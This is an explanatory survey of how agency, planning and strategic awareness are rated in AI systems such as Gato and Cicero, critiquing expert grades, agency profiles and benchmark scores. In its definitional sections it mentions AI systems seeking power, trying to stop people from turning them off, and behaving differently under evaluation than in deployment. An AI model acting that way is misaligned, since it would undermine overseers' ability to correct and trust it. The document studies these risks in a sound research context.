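# How agency, planning and strategic awareness are assessed in generalist and game-playing AI systems

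## What is being rated, and in which systems

AI systems differ in how far they act on their own, how far they plan ahead, and how much they represent of the situation they operate in. Researchers usually call these properties agency, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Interest in them comes largely from work on the risks of advanced AI, because a very capable system with all three could work out that power over people and resources would help it achieve whatever objective it had, and could then seek that power. *AI Systems of Concern* (Matteucci, Avin and colleagues, 2023) groups agent-like behaviour, strategic awareness and long-range planning under the label "Property X" and rates seven well-known systems on it. Gato, a multi-task agent from DeepMind, and Cicero, a program from Meta that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, received the highest ratings. The paper acknowledges that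 Property X has no agreed definition and cannot yet be measured directly.

### Agency, planning and awareness

Agency is the most loosely defined of the terms. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) lists seven definitions from computer science. The oldest, from Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook, counts anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors as an agent, even a thermostat. Shavit and colleagues' 2023 definition requires actions that contribute consistently to goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance. This excludes a thermostat, because its maker fixed all of its behaviour. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat agency as a matter of degree, with four dimensions: autonomy (how much the system does without outside direction), efficacy (how much it can change,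 and in what kind of environment), goal complexity and generality. Their autonomy scale runs from a system that can act only as its user dictates to one that performs every task without oversight. The field has not settled on this or any other scheme, and *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) still notes the lack of consensus. A workable short definition of agency, close to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's, is the degree to which a system pursues objectives by acting on its surroundings without step-by-step direction.

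The definitions of the other two terms come from Carlsmith (2021), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report from the funder Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith says a system engages in agentic planning if it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives and on the basis of models of the world. His standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. The traveller uses a model of cause and effect to pick the actions whose outcomes rate best by some set of criteria. A system qualifies if it does something close enough to this for the same predictions to hold. It doesn't need to use a particular algorithm, have an explicit objective function or long-term goals, or plan in every circumstance. Carlsmith allows that it may be hard to tell whether a given system plans at all.

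To have strategic awareness, a system that plans must do so with models that represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the real-world environment. Carlsmith's test is whether the system could answer two questions about as well as a person can: what would happen if it had more computing power, and what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off. The system must also use this knowledge when it makes plans.

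A system can have some of these properties without the others. A thermostat has a little agency because it acts unattended, but it does not plan and has no model of anything. A chess engine such as DeepMind's AlphaZero does plan, and Carlsmith counts both it and AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, as agentic planners. He says AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because its models cover nothing beyond the Go board.

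The chatbot is nearly the reverse. It may give an excellent answer about what an AI system could do with more computing power, and it may write a decent business plan, but neither answer shows that planning governs what the chatbot does. In the second essay of his 2025 series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith distinguished the capability to plan from behaviour that planning drives. A language model can write a business plan without choosing its words by predicting their consequences and comparing them with those of other words.

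The assessment changes when developers put the same model inside a harness, the software that feeds it observations, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. In that essay Carlsmith judged that existing AI agents already had planning-driven behaviour "at least in weak forms". He found it harder to say whether these agents consider plans that include seizing power, or whether they pursue consequences far enough into the future for power to be useful.

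Ratings of game-playing systems often conflate skill at strategy inside a game with awareness of power in the real world. Games have territory, threats and sometimes allies, so a program that handles them well looks strategically aware in the ordinary sense of the words. Matteucci and colleagues credit Gato with strategic awareness "within each domain of application", but this meets Carlsmith's definition only if one of those domains is the real world. A program can be unbeatable at a board game and contain no representation of the people outside it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy scale does distinguish between simulated and physical environments, giving comprehensive control of a simulated environment the same middling grade as tightly constrained action in a physical one.

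### The parts of a game-playing system

A position from noughts and crosses is enough to introduce the basic concepts. X holds two opposite corners, O holds the centre, and it is O's turn. Two corners and four edges are free. If O takes a corner, X takes the last one, which blocks O's diagonal and creates two threats at once. O can stop only one, so O loses. If O takes any edge, correct play by both sides leads to a draw.

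A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in a situation. In modern systems it is usually a neural network. Suppose O's policy generally favors corners, and gives each open corner 40% and each open edge 5%. It will choose a corner, and therefore a losing move, 80% of the time. A *value function* is a learned estimate of how well things will turn out from a given situation. If a win for O counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, an accurate value function returns −1 after a corner move and 0 after an edge move.

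*Search* means computing the consequences of possible future moves before choosing one. In its simplest form the program takes each of its own moves *a*, considers every reply *b*, and assumes that the opponent will pick the reply that hurts most. It then plays

*a*\* = arg max*ₐ* min*_b* *v*(*a*, *b*),

where *v*(*a*, *b*) is the value of the position after both moves. For a corner the worst case is −1 and for an edge it is 0, so the program plays an edge, whatever its policy would have preferred. Noughts and crosses is small enough for a program to follow every line to the end of the game and do without a value function. Chess is not, and there the value function lets the search stop after some number of moves and estimate the rest.

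Developers obtain a policy in two main ways. *Imitation learning*, also called behavioural cloning, trains it to copy recorded behaviour, so if the recorded players often chose corners, the policy will too. *Self-play* trains it on games against copies of itself, and if corner moves lose often enough, the policy shifts probability from corners to edges. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues point out in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) that in finite two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, certain self-play algorithms converge on a policy that is unbeatable in expectation. This guarantee does not hold when players have reason to cooperate, because the copies may settle on conventions that no human partner shares.

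*Ablation* means removing or disabling one part of a system and measuring what changes. Removing search from the O-player that favours corners makes its results collapse, which shows that they depended on search. If an O-player's policy already favours edges, its results stay the same without search. This shows that the policy doesn't need explicit search to achieve them, but not how it came to do so.

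That is why winning is poor evidence of planning. The O-player that favours edges may have worked out its move, or may be repeating what good players did in this position. Chess has real examples of every arrangement. Stockfish relies mainly on classical search. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes this as alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines that cannot affect the choice, with a neural network now helping to evaluate positions. AlphaZero learned by self-play and chooses its moves with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples lines of play and looks further into the promising ones. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Stockfish was rated 3652 on one list of chess programs, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, was rated 3444.

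A third kind of engine plays without explicit search. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), from Google DeepMind, describes a network of 270 million parameters trained to predict Stockfish's evaluations of every legal move in 530 million positions. The network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the site Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but this rating is not directly comparable with those on the computer list, which uses a different scale. Preparing the training data did involve search, which took Stockfish the equivalent of about 8,864 days of computing on a single thread. The network also plays well in positions that were not in its training data, so lookup cannot fully explain its performance. Its playing strength alone does not settle whether it computes anything like consequences internally.

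### Gato

Gato is a generalist agent that uses one set of weights to act in many different tasks. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with 1.2 billion parameters on 604 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, navigation in 3D environments and stacking blocks with a real robot arm, as well as on text and captioned images. Most of the control data records the observations and actions of specialist agents, each trained on its own task by reinforcement learning (trial and reward). The researchers found it effective to keep only episodes that reached at least 80% of the expert's return. They converted all the data into one long sequence of tokens, the numbered units that language models process, and trained the network to predict the next token whenever it was text or an action.

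Gato receives a demonstration of the task and the current observation, produces an action token by token without any search, then receives the next observation and repeats. Its training did not require it to predict the images or sensor readings that would follow an action, so it was not directly trained to model consequences, although it could have learned to do so as a by-product. Gato therefore learned by imitation on a very wide scale, and its breadth is evidence of generality more than of planning. Under Carlsmith's permissive standard, the lack of a search step does not rule out planning, but evidence that Gato plans would have to come from something other than its design.

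### Diplomacy and Cicero

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, who play the powers of Europe from 1901 on. The map has 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centres, and a player who holds 18 centres wins outright. In each spring and autumn turn, the players first talk privately in pairs, and their promises are not binding. Then they all submit their orders simultaneously. A unit can hold its place, move to a neighbouring region, or support another unit, including another player's, and fleets can carry armies across water. Equal support on both sides usually produces a standoff, so a player makes little progress alone against a competent neighbour and needs partners, any of whom may be lying. Outright wins are rare. In Cicero's games, play stopped at the end of 1908 and each player's share of the score was proportional to the square of the number of centres they held, so ten centres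 gave four times as large a share as five.

Cicero combines a language model with a planning module. Bakhtin and colleagues took a 2.7-billion-parameter model trained on internet text and trained it further on messages from 40,408 human games. A player that only imitates humans is easy to deceive. Meta's announcement, *CICERO* (2022), gives the example of an opponent who writes that he is glad both sides agreed that Cicero's unit would leave Paris. In the recorded games, such messages appear only after a real agreement, so a purely imitative player might move out even when that is a blunder.

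Cicero's planning module predicts what every player will do, given the board and the conversation, then revises those predictions based on which moves would benefit each player. It then picks an action for Cicero. The planned moves for Cicero and the player it is writing to form the *intent* of a message, and the language model writes candidate messages to fit it. Filters discard candidates that are nonsensical, contradict the intent or reveal too much. The planner uses a policy and a value function learned through self-play, with a penalty for straying too far from how humans play.

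Unlike Gato, Cicero thus has planning built into its design, but that planning is narrow. Bakhtin and colleagues report that Cicero reasoned about dialogue only in terms of the current turn's actions and did not model how a message might affect a relationship over the rest of the game. Its planner works with units, regions and supply centres. The language model may well have learned sentences about computing power and off-switches from the internet, but the planner has no means of using them, so Cicero fails Carlsmith's test for much the same reason as AlphaGo.

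### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have gone about assessing such systems in several ways, and the methods answer different questions.

| Evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Expert ratings | How agentic or aware do informed judges take a system to be, and do they agree with one another? |
| Scores across many tasks | How widely can one system act, and how well compared with specialists? |
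| Results in strategy and negotiation games | Does the system succeed against opponents who adapt and bargain? |
| Ablations, including the removal of search | Which part of the system produces the success? |
| Measures of goal-directedness | How far does the pursuit of a goal explain the behaviour? |
| Studies of a network's internals | Does the network represent future moves, and do those representations affect its choice? |
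| Tests of strategic awareness | Does the system represent its real situation and what power would bring, and does it use this when it plans? |

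## Ratings by expert judgement

An expert can rate a system by reading how it works and looking at what it has done, without access to the system or a test environment. Matteucci and colleagues produced their seven Property X ratings this way, acting as the experts themselves. Other researchers prefer profiles or scoring rubrics to a single grade. All of these methods depend on how clearly the raters have defined what they are grading, and on whether a different rater would give the same answer.

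### The Property X table

Matteucci and colleagues use the name "Property X" for whatever makes an advanced AI system dangerous in itself, regardless of who operates it or where it runs. Earlier writers had proposed several candidates: instrumental rationality (choosing the actions most likely to bring about a goal), agency, consequentialist reasoning, and Carlsmith's pairing of agentic planning with strategic awareness. Matteucci and colleagues group these together because earlier work had linked them all to power-seeking. They think Property X is very likely a cluster of linked characteristics, and that the cluster may change over time.

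They describe AI risk along two axes, capability and Property X, with danger arising when both are high. They compare capability to total electricity generating capacity and Property X to carbon emissions. They therefore want to steer developers towards systems that are capable but low in Property X, which they expect could still deliver most of the benefits of advanced AI, for example in drug discovery and disease diagnosis. They concede that restrictions would affect fields that reward high autonomy and long-term planning, such as military operations and autonomous scientific discovery. The policy makes sense only if raters can grade Property X separately from capability.

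| System | Rating | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None/Low | No agency or long-term planning; narrow domain |
| Facial recognition | None/Low | No agency or strategic planning; possibly limited strategic awareness, from modelling human emotions |
| Tesla's self-driving software | None/Low | Short-term planning in a narrow domain; possibly limited strategic awareness, from modelling other road users |
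| A simulated, evolving nematode worm | Low | Agential planning; very limited strategic awareness; restricted domain |
| ChatGPT | Low/Medium | No agency or strategic planning; possibly strategic awareness, from modelling users' preferences and behaviour |
| Cicero | Medium | Plans as an agent and plans strategically, but only in one restricted domain |
| Gato | High | Plans as an agent and is strategically aware in every domain where it operates, and covers many of them |

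The four authors offered the table as an illustration. They said they believed experts' ratings of Property X would show high inter-rater agreement, but they did not test this. They published one joint grade per system, so readers cannot tell how closely the four agreed with one another.

### What the grades reflect

Gato's place at the top is the clearest problem. It was rated High for planning and having strategic awareness "across a range of domains", while Cicero was rated Medium for planning in a restricted one. Apart from breadth, the reasons for the two ratings are nearly identical. But Matteucci and colleagues define capability as "competence and generality", so breadth belongs on the capability axis. The same problem affects the lower ratings of AlphaFold, Tesla's software and the nematode, where the reasons all include a narrow or restricted domain.

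The authors argue that more capable systems are likely to have fuller models of the world, which may increase strategic awareness. If so, breadth is one of the causes of Property X, which is a reason to measure it separately rather than count it in the grade. A rater who counts breadth in the grade can no longer check whether broader systems really are higher in the rest of the cluster.

Even leaving breadth aside, Gato probably does not deserve credit for "agential planning". Unlike Gato, Cicero has a built-in planner, so a rater who looked only at planning would probably rank Cicero higher.

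The treatment of strategic awareness is also loose. Matteucci and colleagues describe it as an understanding of the world "through a lens of power and capacity to influence outcomes". Yet they count modelling the emotions on a face, or another driver's intentions, as potential strategic awareness, and neither has much to do with power. This matters most for ChatGPT, which is listed in the table with potential awareness but no agency or strategic planning. It still ranks above the nematode, which does plan. The paper gives no rule for weighing the components against each other, so it is hard to tell why possible awareness should count for more than actual planning.

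The paper also does not explain what each grade means. Elsewhere it says that AI systems have achieved these characteristics "only to a very limited extent", which is hard to reconcile with a High rating for Gato unless High means high compared with the other six systems. If the scale is relative, the grades would have to change whenever someone added a more agentic system to the list, such as a 2026 coding agent that works unattended for hours.

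The paper responds to the objection that Property X is vague. It argues that even a vague cluster can guide policy, especially since better definitions and tests should follow, and that trying out policies will help to show which indicators are useful. This is a fair reply when the policy directs attention or research funding, because nobody needs an exact grade to decide that autonomous planning agents deserve closer study than protein-structure predictors. The reply is weaker for the kind of rule the paper also suggests, in which a regulator scores systems on a rubric and a high enough score triggers further requirements, such as audit logs and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour). If the threshold were High, whether the rule applied to Gato could depend entirely on whether breadth counts.

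They also propose to rate only systems that are already highly capable, because evaluating Property X would be intrusive and costly, and because the danger comes from combining it with high capability. A regulator would pick out these systems using nine indicators, including training compute, number of parameters, training time and amount of data. This seems a sensible way to save effort, but it makes the double counting worse, because breadth would help to qualify a system for evaluation and then raise its grade as well. Two of the indicators, the degree of human supervision and whether the system acts as its operators expect, arguably have more to do with agency than with capability. The size indicator also fits the table badly. Gato has fewer than half as many parameters as Cicero's language model, so a regulator who went by size would examine Cicero first.

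### Agreement between raters

Inter-rater agreement is how closely independent judges' ratings of the same systems match, beyond what chance would produce. For grades that come in order, statisticians often use weighted kappa. With linear weights, a disagreement of three steps counts three times as much as a disagreement of one step. The formula is

κ = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ,

where *D*ₒ is the average gap between the two raters' grades for the same system, and *D*ₑ is the average gap to expect if the second rater had dealt out the same set of grades at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

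A made-up example with a second rater shows how the measure behaves on the Property X table. If None/Low is coded as 0, Low as 1, Low/Medium as 2, Medium as 3 and High as 4, the published ratings are 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. This coding assumes that all the steps are equally large, which the paper never claims. Suppose the second rater agrees about six of the systems but gives Gato a 1 instead of a 4, on the grounds that it only copies other agents. The second rater's ratings are then 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 1.

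The gaps add up to 3 over seven systems, so *D*ₒ = 3/7, or about 0.43. To find *D*ₑ, compare every grade from one rater with every grade from the other. The gaps in these 49 pairs add up to 71, so *D*ₑ = 71/49, or about 1.45. Hence

κ = 1 − (3/7) / (71/49) = 1 − 21/71 ≈ 0.70.

By a common rule of thumb, values from 0.61 to 0.80 mean substantial agreement. But the raters differed by three steps on the top-rated system, which the second rater gave the same rating as a simulated worm.

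Two variations show where the 0.70 comes from.

| Comparison with the published ratings | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Second rater gives Gato 1 instead of 4 | 0.70 |
| The same, but leaving out the three None/Low systems | 0.40 |
| Second rater puts the nematode, ChatGPT and Cicero one step higher | 0.76 |

Much of the agreement in the original example comes from AlphaFold, facial recognition and Tesla's software, which are easy to put at the bottom. Without them, kappa falls to 0.40, although no ratings have changed. In the last row, the same three steps of disagreement are spread over three systems. Kappa is only slightly higher than in the first row, although the raters now agree that no system ranks above Gato.

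Even if Matteucci and colleagues are right to expect high agreement, it would therefore still be unclear whether Gato is high in Property X. A more informative study would use many systems from the contested middle of the scale and publish the disagreements for each one. It would also collect separate grades for planning, awareness and breadth, since two raters may agree about Gato simply because both count breadth.

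### Profiles instead of a single grade

One way to avoid these problems is to stop adding everything up. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, places each system at a point in a space with five dimensions:

- **Goal-directedness.** The system seeks out certain states and maintains them when something disturbs it. At a high level, it chooses actions by calculating the value of their likely outcomes, where a system with a lower level relies on learned habits.
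- **Autonomy.** The system starts acting by itself. ChatGPT lacks even this, Dung argues, because it waits for a prompt. Autonomy is higher when the system's behaviour comes from its own learning and less from what its designers put in.
- **Efficacy.** The system affects the world without someone else carrying out its actions. A language model that only writes text for a person to act on has no efficacy, and a program that acts in a virtual world has a little.
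- **Planning.** The system makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or makes predictions over a long period.
- **Intentionality.** The system acts for reasons. Dung proposes that it is enough for a system to have beliefs and to be able to reflect on its reasons and revise or endorse them.

Dung took the notion of efficacy and the definition of planning from a 2023 paper by Chan and colleagues, *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, which treats agency as something a system can have more or less of. Dung departs from a simple scale of more and less, because a system may be ahead in one respect and behind in another. System A is more agentic than system B only if it is at least equal on all five dimensions and higher on at least one:

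*aᵢ* ≥ *bᵢ* for every dimension *i*, and *aⱼ* > *bⱼ* for at least one dimension *j*.

Under this rule, Gato and Cicero probably cannot be ranked against each other. Gato has moved blocks with a real robot arm, so it has more efficacy than Cicero, which acts only within a game. But Cicero has the stronger claim to planning. According to Dung, a system can be shown to plan by its algorithm, its training, or its consistent success at long-term goals at the expense of short-term ones. Cicero qualifies by its algorithm, while Gato, which was trained to imitate, could qualify only by its behaviour.

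Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have published actual profiles. They gave four systems a level from 0 to 5 on each of their four dimensions.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Dung's rule ranks Claude 3.5 Sonnet above both ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo, and the Waymo car above AlphaGo. It leaves the other three pairs unordered. Without the generality column, the Waymo car would rank above all three other systems. Here too the ranking depends on whether breadth is part of agency, but this time readers can see the choice and make it themselves.

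Expert ratings of self-driving cars can differ widely. Matteucci and colleagues put Tesla's driving software in their bottom category. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave a Waymo car the highest autonomy and efficacy of the four systems they profiled, because it drives without a human operator and its actions have irreversible physical consequences. The products differ, so the two ratings do not strictly contradict each other. But much of the gap arises because the raters were looking for different things, and a self-driving car has a great deal of independence and physical effect but little understanding of power.

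Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also assigned their own levels, some of which could reasonably have been different. They gave AlphaGo level 3 for autonomy because people have to start and end its games and deal with technical faults. But level 4 is for systems that can perform all tasks independently in certain circumstances, which reasonably describes a program that chooses every move in a game of Go. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also point out that tools, memory or a new deployment can change a system's profile even when the underlying model stays the same, so a rating of "Claude" or "GPT" is incomplete unless it specifies the harness.

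Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, respond to the problem of breadth by separating agency from intelligence. They object that benchmarks for AI agents mix the two, since a system may fail a task because it is incompetent or because it gives up. Their three dimensions of agency are preference rigidity (how consistently the system keeps its preferences across tasks), independent operation, and goal persistence. They suggest measuring these from the network's internal activations, and even increasing or decreasing them, but have not yet tested this. Full separation may be hard to achieve, because they define goal persistence partly as adapting strategies when the initial approach fails, and a more competent system will usually be better at finding a new strategy.

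Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, surveyed the available criteria and grouped them into five dimensions: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence (consistency of memory, context and intent). They list generality under learning and adaptation. Even scales for the same dimension can differ. The survey includes three five-level scales of autonomy, and level 3 means something different on each. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, the system does most tasks alone but needs human input for critical decisions. On Morris and colleagues' scale, the human and the AI collaborate as equals. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the agent takes the initiative in planning and doing the work over long periods, and the user acts as a consultant.

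For some components, Lassiter and Bent found measures that replace judgement with counting. One is the human intervention rate, the share of tasks in which a supervisor had to step in. Two people with the same logs should get the same rate, though they might disagree about whether a system has "intermediate autonomy". The rate still depends on the tasks and on how cautious the supervisor is.

None of these four schemes has a dimension for strategic awareness, one of the properties that led Matteucci and colleagues to rate systems. They give finer detail about agency, describing how independently and persistently a system acts and, in some cases, how far it plans. But a system's profile would be the same whether or not it modelled what it could do with more computing power.

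### The Functional Intentionality Test

The Functional Intentionality Test (FIT) is the closest thing to a scoring rubric. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes it for deciding how much oversight a system needs. Its five dimensions are drawn from the criteria that law and philosophy use to infer intent from conduct. Purpose is keeping to a stable objective, foresight is anticipating consequences, and volition is acting beyond what the prompt asks for. Temporal commitment is persistence over time, and coherence is consistency between means and ends.

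A rater gives each dimension a score from 0 to 4, and the overall score is the plain average:

FIT = (*P* + *F* + *V* + *T* + *C*) / 5.

The average corresponds to one of five intentionality levels. Level 0 covers scores below 1, level 1 starts at 1, level 2 at 2, level 3 at 3, and level 4 at 3.6. Chiappetta and Mahari call these thresholds provisional and expect them to vary with the field of use.

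Unlike the Property X grades, the scores come with descriptions, which Lassiter and Bent reproduce. For volition, 0 is a system that depends fully on prompts, 2 is one that starts simple subplans, and 3 is one that independently launches multi-step plans. For foresight, 2 means identifying the direct outcomes of an action, 3 means anticipating delayed or second-order consequences, and 4 means reliably forecasting across many possible branches. A chess engine meets the description for 4 within chess. Unless the rater also specifies the domain, a high foresight score has the same ambiguity as calling a game-playing program strategically aware.

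Breadth also affects the top scores, because a system must show purpose, volition or coherence across contexts to score 4 on that dimension. If "contexts" means different fields of activity, a system confined to one field can score at most 3 on these three dimensions and 4 on the other two. Its average cannot exceed 17/5 = 3.4, so it cannot reach level 4. That would be an odd result for autonomous weapons, which may be dangerous without being general and which Chiappetta and Mahari name as a high-risk domain.

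The averaging is also sensitive to small disagreements. Chiappetta and Mahari illustrate the test with a hypothetical assistant that drafts and revises commercial contracts for a lawyer. It keeps to its goal across drafts, anticipates legal and financial risks and makes revisions that nobody asked for. They estimate its score at about 3.0, which is level 3, and suggest that the lawyer should have to approve key clauses. Level 3 begins at 3.0, so if a second rater gave one point less on one dimension, the average would be 2.8 and the assistant would drop to level 2. An average can also hide a dangerous combination. A system that scores 0 on foresight and 4 on everything else gets 3.2, which is also level 3, though it pursues its goals persistently without foreseeing the consequences. Chiappetta and Mahari partly allow for this by recommending safeguards for particular dimensions, such as limits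 on long-running tasks when persistence is high and foresight is low.

FIT is a proposal, not a validated benchmark. The reliability of its human scoring is unresolved, and the paper calls for rater protocols and tests of agreement between raters. It also warns that a system might behave differently under evaluation than in deployment.

Norm Ai's *AI agents are becoming “intentional” from a legal perspective* reports domain experts' scores for AI models on legally relevant behaviour, such as autonomy and goal persistence. The average for Anthropic's models rose from 7.39 for Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, to 9.48 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The direction is plausible, but the figures come from a company describing its own research, and the averages do not show how much the experts disagreed. Anthropic's Opus models are also much larger than its Haiku models, so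 some of the increase may reflect size or competence.

### Agency as something observers attribute

All of these schemes assume that a system has some amount of agency for raters to estimate. Timaite and Castelle reject that assumption in *Agents without Agency*. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that agency is a status that people attribute to one another, and sometimes to machines, in particular social situations. They cite the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote in 2001 that agency "is not a quantity that can be measured", and a 2024 study by Anicker and Flaßhoff in which only some of the people who talked to chatbots took them for agents. On this view, researchers should ask when and why people begin to treat a system as an agent.

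Their argument centres on accountability. They use "agent" to mean someone whom others can praise, blame or ask for reasons, and who has rights and duties to act. They checked six definitions of agents from 1990s AI research against this standard. All six include control over behaviour, but only one, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, includes any element of accountability. They criticise Kasirzadeh and Gabriel for relying uncritically on definitions from AI research. They also see a commercial motive in talk of increasingly agentic AI, because a company can more easily shift blame to its product once it has persuaded the public that the product is an agent.

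This last point is serious, but it concerns how people use ratings and does not show that there is nothing to rate. Dung replies more directly that attributions can be mistaken. Research finds that superficial features, such as physical appearance, strongly influence how people attribute minds to machines, yet these features have no bearing on what a system will do. Dung accepts that saying a system has a goal means that attributing the goal helps to predict, understand or control its behaviour. But he adds that the patterns that make the attribution useful are in the behaviour, regardless of who observes it. For example, a chess engine will attack a weakly defended queen whether or not its opponent thinks of the engine as an agent.

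Legal practice lends some support to both sides. *The Phantom Agent*, a law article about AI and responsibility, argues that courts infer intent, impute it and sometimes treat it as a fiction in order to allocate blame and manage risk, and that legal intent has never been a simple report of someone's mental state. To that extent, intent is a status that institutions confer. But when courts infer intent, they use evidence that people can dispute. Chiappetta and Mahari rely on this when they turn legal criteria into scores, and they state that their test does not attribute consciousness or moral agency to the system.

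The two views also apply to different questions. If a self-driving car hits someone, who is answerable (the manufacturer, the owner or the passenger) depends on social and legal arrangements, and measuring the car can't settle it. But whether the car would have braked for a pedestrian who stepped out a second earlier is a fact about the car. Carlsmith's definitions are predictive, since he wants to know whether a system would act to gain or keep power, and such a prediction can be wrong even if every observer agrees with it.

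The objection is hardest to answer when grades rest on impressions alone. When Matteucci and colleagues gave Gato a rating of "High", they recorded what four informed people attributed to it, and did not use a test that could have shown the rating to be wrong.

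## Scores across many tasks

A benchmark score, unlike an expert's grade, can turn out lower than a system's developers hoped. Gato's developers tested it on hundreds of tasks, so their results are the obvious measured evidence to check against its "High" rating. The results are good evidence of how widely Gato could act in 2022, but much weaker evidence that it planned. Newer benchmarks test agents on games they have not trained on, which makes copying harder, but it is less clear how much of a score is due to the model and how much to the software around it.

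### Gato's scores

Reed and colleagues ran Gato 50 times on each simulated control task it had trained on and averaged the results. They converted each average into an expert-normalised score, on which 0% is a random policy and 100% is the expert agent that supplied the training data for that task:

score = 100% × (*G* − *R*) / (*E* − *R*).

Here *G* is Gato's average result, *R* is the random policy's and *E* is the expert's. The conversion puts tasks with unrelated scoring systems on one scale.

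In an invented game, a random policy gets 100 points, an average person 500 and the expert agent 2,100. If Gato averages 700, its score is (700 − 100) / (2,100 − 100) = 30%, which looks poor even though Gato has beaten the average person. Similarly, Gato averaged only 30.9% on the 51 standard Atari games, but it matched or beat the average human score on 23 of them and got more than twice the human score on 11.

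The best-known result is that Gato scored above 50% on over 450 of 604 tasks. That denominator is slightly too large, because it includes eight sets of text and images that have no random policy or expert agent to compare Gato with. The other 596 are control tasks, one of which used the real robot arm and was tested separately. With the remaining 595 tasks as the denominator, the share is about 76% instead of 75%. The paper gives average scores for domains that contain 542 of these tasks, and if the count covered only those, the share would be 83%.

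It matters more what counts as one task.

| Domain | Tasks | Gato's average score |
|---|---|---|
| BabyAI, following instructions on a grid | 46 | 93.2% |
| DeepMind Lab, first-person 3D levels | 254 | 91.4% |
| Meta-World, simulated robot arm | 45 | 87.0% |
| DM Manipulation Playground, simulated robot arm | 4 | 83.8% |
| Sokoban, box-pushing puzzles | 1 | 68.0% |
| DM Control Suite, from physical readings | 30 | 63.6% |
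| Modular RL, walking bodies of various shapes | 38 | 62.9% |
| Procgen, generated arcade games | 16 | 60.8% |
| Block stacking in simulation | 1 | 58.0% |
| Atari, alternative games | 28 | 57.8% |
| Atari, standard games | 51 | 30.9% |
| DM Control Suite, from images | 28 | 26.3% |

DeepMind Lab supplies 254 of the tasks. The scores in the table average about 76% if every task counts equally, but 65% if every domain does. Most of the DeepMind Lab levels also keep nearly the same map between episodes and vary mainly in things like wall colours and lighting, so a policy could do well on them by memorising a route.

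Some low scores may also reflect trouble interpreting images more than trouble choosing actions. In the two Control Suite rows, Gato did far better with physical readings than with images, although the scores are not strictly comparable because the two sets of data came from different expert agents.

### What copying leaves open

As with the chess network trained on Stockfish's evaluations, a high score does not show whether Gato worked out the consequences of its actions or reproduced what its experts had learned.

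In a second Atari experiment, Reed and colleagues trained a network as large as Gato on only the 51 standard Atari games, and its results closely followed its training data. It beat the average human on 44 games, all of them games where the experts that generated the data had done so too. On the other seven, the experts had also scored below the average human. Training on a single domain brought the network's performance closer to that of the experts.

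Gato also had little capacity to carry a plan from one time step to the next. Its context held 1,024 tokens, which sometimes covered only a few time steps because a single image observation could take more than a hundred. In most tests, a memory mechanism preserved some information from earlier steps. On the real robot, however, the researchers cut the context length to 1 so that Gato could make 20 decisions a second. Any planning Gato did there had to start over at each step.

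Sokoban comes closest to a test of planning, because a player who pushes a box into a corner cannot pull it out, and one bad move can make the puzzle unsolvable. Gato's 68% could mean that it often planned ahead, or that it had learned enough of the expert's habits to avoid most traps. Testing it on puzzles that differ systematically from its training data would help distinguish these explanations, as would examining the network's internals.

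### Four tasks removed from training

Reed and colleagues also tested whether training on many tasks helped Gato learn new ones. They removed all data for four tasks, trained a smaller version with 364 million parameters, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on between one and 1,000 demonstrations of a removed task. They used fine-tuning because Gato's context was too short to hold an informative demonstration in the prompt.

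To find out which earlier training mattered, they compared the version trained on everything with three others: one trained only on the removed task's domain, one trained only on text and images, and one with no earlier training.

| Removed task | What earlier training did |
|---|---|
| Swinging up and balancing a pole on a cart | All the data helped most, and the task's own domain came second. Text and images gave no benefit. |
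| Assembly with a simulated robot arm | The order was the same with smaller differences. Text and images alone made results worse. |
| Collecting apples in the right order, in DeepMind Lab | The task's own domain was enough to approach the maximum. Text and images helped. |
| Atari boxing | Earlier training gave no benefit, and the network without any seemed to do best. |

The researchers suggest that images of boxing differ too much from the rest of the data for Gato to apply what it learned there. They explain the apple result similarly, saying that DeepMind Lab's pictures look natural enough for captioned images to help. If so, transfer depended heavily on visual resemblance. The boxing result is hard to reconcile with an ability to plan in any new game, but it does not prove that Gato could not plan, because a planner that cannot interpret the picture will also fail.

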